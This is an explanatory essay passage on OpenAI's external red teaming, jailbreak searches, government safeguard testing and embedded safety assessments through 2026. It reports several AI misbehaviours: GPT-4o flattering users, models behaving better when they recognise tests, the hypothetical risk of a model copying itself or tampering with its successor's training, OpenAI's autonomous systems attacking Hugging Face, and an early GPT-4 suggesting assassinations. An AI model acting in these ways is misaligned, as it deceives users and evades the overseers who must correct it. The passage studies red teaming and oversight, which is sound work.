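By 2026, the outside testing that OpenAI described in most detail focused on a few severe risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports targeted red teaming for cybersecurity and biology, along with feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes more than a month of work by four private red teaming organizations, whose main task was to find universal jailbreaks.

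OpenAI let these firms see things ordinary users can't, including the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and, immediately, how the classifiers had labeled an attack. It prefers firms it has worked with over many launches, because they know its policies and build up their techniques over time. This is nearly the opposite of the network's promise to emphasize new perspectives. Long familiarity helps testers break a layered defense, though a new perspective may be more useful for noticing unexpected harms.

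Automated red teaming grew alongside the firms' work. In 2024, OpenAI wrote that automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that failed. To address this, its researchers proposed using one model to generate harmful goals and training another to trick the target into meeting them. The attacker earns a reward for success and a further reward for attacks that differ from its earlier ones.

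SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes a more recent system, which sends a prompt, reads the reply, drops what fails and builds on what works. GPT-Red can run far more attacks than a human team could.

OpenAI's automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. OpenAI tested the best jailbreak it found on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. Against the safeguards of the time, the jailbreak succeeded on 10% of the tasks, and after OpenAI strengthened them, it succeeded on none.

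That zero applies to one attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute found other universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own testing, often within hours.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the company again used four private firms, which combined human and automated methods. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and the company added safeguards against them. OpenAI's internal attackers could read the model's reasoning and the confidential safeguard policies, so the results are not a fair comparison of people and machines. One part of the automated work used about 200,000 GPU hours. That figure excludes the computing power used by the attacking models, so it does not show that OpenAI searched less than it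 had for GPT-5.6.

### What human experts still add

Automated attackers do best when success is easy to score, such as whether a model completes a hacking task. Network members and other experts often found harms that were harder to score. Nobody had a score for a model imitating its user's voice until people heard it happen, and o1's problem with health questions was in the policy that a grader would have enforced.

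Experts also know what a correct answer looks like, and OpenAI now gets some of that knowledge through organizations. The biosecurity group SecureBio evaluated Astra with its own test, which includes requests that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse. OpenAI reports that Astra, with its safeguards on, refused 82.9% of these requests, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI also still evaluates models on difficult requests from human red teamers.

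Human testers therefore have a narrower role than they had with GPT-4, and Ahmad and colleagues expected that role to get harder. As models improve, testers need more knowledge to judge whether an answer is dangerous and more effort to produce a jailbreak. A chemist who could easily spot GPT-4's mistakes may need days in a laboratory to find a newer model's mistakes.

Ahmad and colleagues also concede that even a late campaign may underestimate a product's risks, because products keep changing after release, and that smaller developers may be unable to afford this kind of testing. The work can also hurt testers, because they have to think like attackers and read disturbing material. They consider this a particular concern for members of marginalized groups. They recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent, and expect automation to reduce the time people spend on such material.

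## The case against company-run testing, and the evidence on it

A company with a product to sell chooses the testers, the version of the model they see and the time they get. It then decides what to publish and whether to release the model anyway. OpenAI's critics can therefore argue that problems can be missed, left unpublished or ignored even if its testers are careful and its staff act in good faith. Better testers would not solve this, because the company would still control what happened to their findings.

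OpenAI finds and fixes serious flaws through outside testing, as it did with GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices, and critics can accept that. They doubt that a tester's warning would stop a release the company badly wanted, or that the public would learn of the warning. The dispute is about how independent the testers are, how much access and time they get, and how much power they have over release.

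### Who picks the testers

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha, Deng and colleagues compared recent red-teaming exercises in the AI industry and surveyed the research literature. They found that the term "red teaming" covered very different activities, often with a vague purpose. Exercises differed in what people tested, who did the testing and with what resources, and what happened to the results.

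Feffer and colleagues objected to presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk, which they thought came close to "security theater", measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. They did not call red teaming worthless, and they allowed that companies might be using it effectively in private. They also drew up a list of questions to guide future exercises.

OpenAI has since answered some of these questions in general terms in its 2024 white paper on external red teaming. It has disclosed less about particular campaigns, so readers can't judge how thorough the testing was. For example, it did not disclose the number of raters in the o1 comparison.

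Another remedy is to let people test without an invitation. In March 2024 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbor". Companies' terms of use forbade many of the things safety researchers would try, so anyone who attacked a public chatbot risked losing their account or being sued. The signatories wanted companies to promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed the rules for disclosing flaws. They also wanted protection from account suspensions, with independent reviewers helping to decide which researchers qualified.

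*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies' own access programs are a poor substitute for independent research access, because the programs represent few communities, have too little funding and are not independent of corporate incentives. The last complaint fits the network best, since the network pays its members and recruits widely.

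OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its existing legal safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Longpre and colleagues noted that the scope remained somewhat unclear. A promise not to sue also doesn't prevent account bans. OpenAI can exempt testers from these bans, as it did in 2025 when it switched off its banning system for testers from the British government. Even a complete safe harbor would cover only models that the public can already use, so anyone who wants to test a model before release would still need the company's permission.

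The best evidence in OpenAI's favor comes from testers. Sherwood News spoke to four of them in 2024, and most thought that OpenAI took safety seriously and that the process was robust and well thought out. Most also said that the company listened to their feedback and made changes to address problems they found. One GPT-4 tester described the staff in charge as "a bunch of very busy people trying to do infinite work" and found the work hectic, but did not think OpenAI was rushing it.

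These accounts are evidence against the charge of theater, at least as it concerns the staff's intentions. They are weaker evidence on whether the testing was independent. OpenAI had chosen all four people, and because a tester usually sees only one part of a campaign, none of them could know what happened to everyone else's findings. Leonard Tang of Haize Labs, which worked for both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, told Sherwood News that the industry needed third-party testers "totally divorced from any sort of conflict of interest".

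### How much testers see, and for how long

In April 2025 Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Her article, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, drew on eight people familiar with the process. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release, but some of those testing o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

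OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. It said it tested models thoroughly for catastrophic risks in particular. Automation is a weak answer to the GPT-4 tester's point about dangers that nobody had yet written a test for.

The later record is mixed. Four private firms spent more than a month testing GPT-5.6, so OpenAI has not cut every campaign to a few days. For GPT-5, OpenAI has given the total testing hours and the number of testers, but readers can't tell from those figures how many weeks passed between the first test and the decision to release.

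The Financial Times also reported a complaint that OpenAI often tested earlier snapshots of its models rather than the versions it released. OpenAI said the snapshots were "basically identical" to the final models. A few months later, it gave a more specific answer about o3 in *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), a set of replies to a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety. OpenAI said third-party assessors received both early snapshots of o3 and the final launch candidates. If so, they could check whether the model had changed, though a final candidate is of limited use to assessors who have only a few days with it.

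Government testers got much more in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what it gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for work on safeguards against biological misuse:

- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public
- versions of the models with some guardrails removed
- OpenAI's internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations
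- the option of having particular safeguards switched off during tests

The work began in May and continued through two launches, ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI changed its products, enforcement and classifier training in response. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end.

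Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, and later tested the released product. CAISI found two flaws that a sophisticated attacker could have used to control the computer systems the agent could access and impersonate the user on other websites. Its attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

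The government work is good evidence for both sides. OpenAI gave outsiders deep access, they found serious problems, and it fixed them. But they found the most striking flaws in a product that people were already using, after the company had done its own checks. OpenAI concluded that ongoing work of this kind can achieve more than a single round of pre-launch tests, which is close to what its critics had argued. It also pointed out that real attackers would lack the institutes' advantages, so some of the failures AISI found would be much harder for them to reach. The arrangements were voluntary, and the published account is OpenAI's own.

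By 2026 some evaluators thought that even unhurried tests of a finished model came too late. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, made this argument in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Companies use their models internally long before the public does, so a misaligned model could start running copies of itself without permission inside the company, or tamper with the training of its successor, before any outside tester saw it. Apollo also argued that many risks depend on company procedures that a tester with access only to the model can't examine, such as whether monitoring covers every use of the model and what staff do after an alarm. It added that models can often recognize a test and may behave better during one.

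Apollo Research's main example was an attack by OpenAI's own autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Apollo concluded that testing the final version could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in the remedy it proposed, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, with staff working inside an AI company. Its point about timing still holds, and it applies to the network too. OpenAI can call on members at any stage of development, but the network's published terms do not give them access to training records, internal monitoring or information about how staff use a model.

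### Who decides on release

A tester who finds something alarming can report it, but OpenAI decides how to respond, even though Ahmad and colleagues wanted "externally specified thresholds" alongside red teaming.

OpenAI sets its own thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to measure severe risks and decide what safeguards a model needs before release. But the company can change the framework, and when it did so in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

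In the same month, OpenAI clearly overruled some of its testers. It released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them excessively, then withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI disclosed that some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because its standard evaluations looked good and users in a trial liked the new version. OpenAI called this the wrong decision and said it would give such warnings more weight. These testers were doing internal checks and were not, as far as anyone has said, network members. Like network members, though, they could warn the company but could not delay the launch.

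The best-known personal account is by Nathan Labenz, an AI entrepreneur and podcast host who in 2022 tested an early version of GPT-4 that had few safeguards. Labenz told Sherwood News that when he played an anti-AI radical who wanted to slow progress, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and gave names and reasons. He compared that version to a car without seat belts, needlessly dangerous but not being driven on the road.

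Labenz worried more about the testing itself. In a thread on X in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and then took him back, he wrote that the effort had seemed too weak for such a powerful model. He thought many testers did little, and OpenAI would not tell them what safeguards it planned. He took his concerns to a board member who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had not tried it. According to Labenz, OpenAI then removed him from the program because it had heard that he was talking to people outside the company. The board member later wrote that they had heard of his "indiscretions" and would deal with the matter internally.

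OpenAI lists Labenz among its GPT-4 testers, and he has published some of the instructions he received. He is the only source for the exchange with the board member and the reason for his removal. Even by his account, OpenAI may have had an ordinary reason to remove him, since he had discussed a confidential model with outsiders. He also credited OpenAI with taking care over GPT-4's eventual release. His story is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI punishes criticism, but better evidence that a tester in 2022 had no recognized way to take a concern beyond the team running the tests.

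### The embedded assessments of November 2026

On 12 September 2026 Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Anthropic had just made a similar pledge, and details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed many people in the field. Ten days later OpenAI published its priorities and principles for independent evaluation, written by Lama Ahmad. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wanted outsiders to examine its safety cases, structured arguments that it is managing the risks of an activity adequately. Assessors would get enough access to "challenge our assumptions", and developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

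The program began on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations, each with its own subject:

- Apollo Research examines whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, in training, in tests or in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.
- METR looks for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (training in which a model earns rewards for success). A further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring may follow.
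- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reviews how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, helps monitor and debug training runs.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month assignment for a team of six working inside OpenAI. Transluce's assignment lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

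The four are not equally independent of OpenAI. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought its role looked much like contract work. He still welcomed the extra help, and cited a report that Goodfire had turned down an acquisition by OpenAI for over $5 billion.

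### What the assessors may publish

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo's terms are similar. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but the terms explicitly say it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable.

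Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Transluce will list the access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its work. Readers who know that evidence is missing can discount a reassuring conclusion. These terms improve on the supplier terms that OpenAI published in 2025, which required an assessor to get written approval before publishing anything.

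A separate rule covers conversations with staff. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was down for a week, for example, Apollo could report the outage if it found the gap in the logs. Without the logs or an attestation, it could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how that limited its conclusions.

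The strictest rule bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce will have access to at least one of them. The public report will therefore cover only released models, even though Apollo argues for embedding largely because of what happens before release. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee, whereas Labenz had to improvise such a channel in 2022.

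### Why critics say the pledge is unmet

The clearest evidence comes from Transluce, a participant, which wrote that its access goes beyond what external evaluators have generally had but "is not comparable to" an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for more access.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported more detailed objections. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees. She argued that interviews matter because employees can point out what an outsider has missed. Apollo can speak freely only with staff on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read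 OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He was also one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, so he may have a grievance, but Transluce's description of its own access supports his factual point.

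OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Ahmad said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. These points may all be true, and they are a fair defense of a pilot, but they do not show that OpenAI has kept the September pledge. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI linked the program to the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from late September, and did not mention Altman's promise. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that OpenAI is also one of six companies that have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026.

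The limits may already be affecting the work. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale thought this might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. EconoTimes is a small outlet, and it is too early to call the assessment a failure because Apollo's four months had barely begun.
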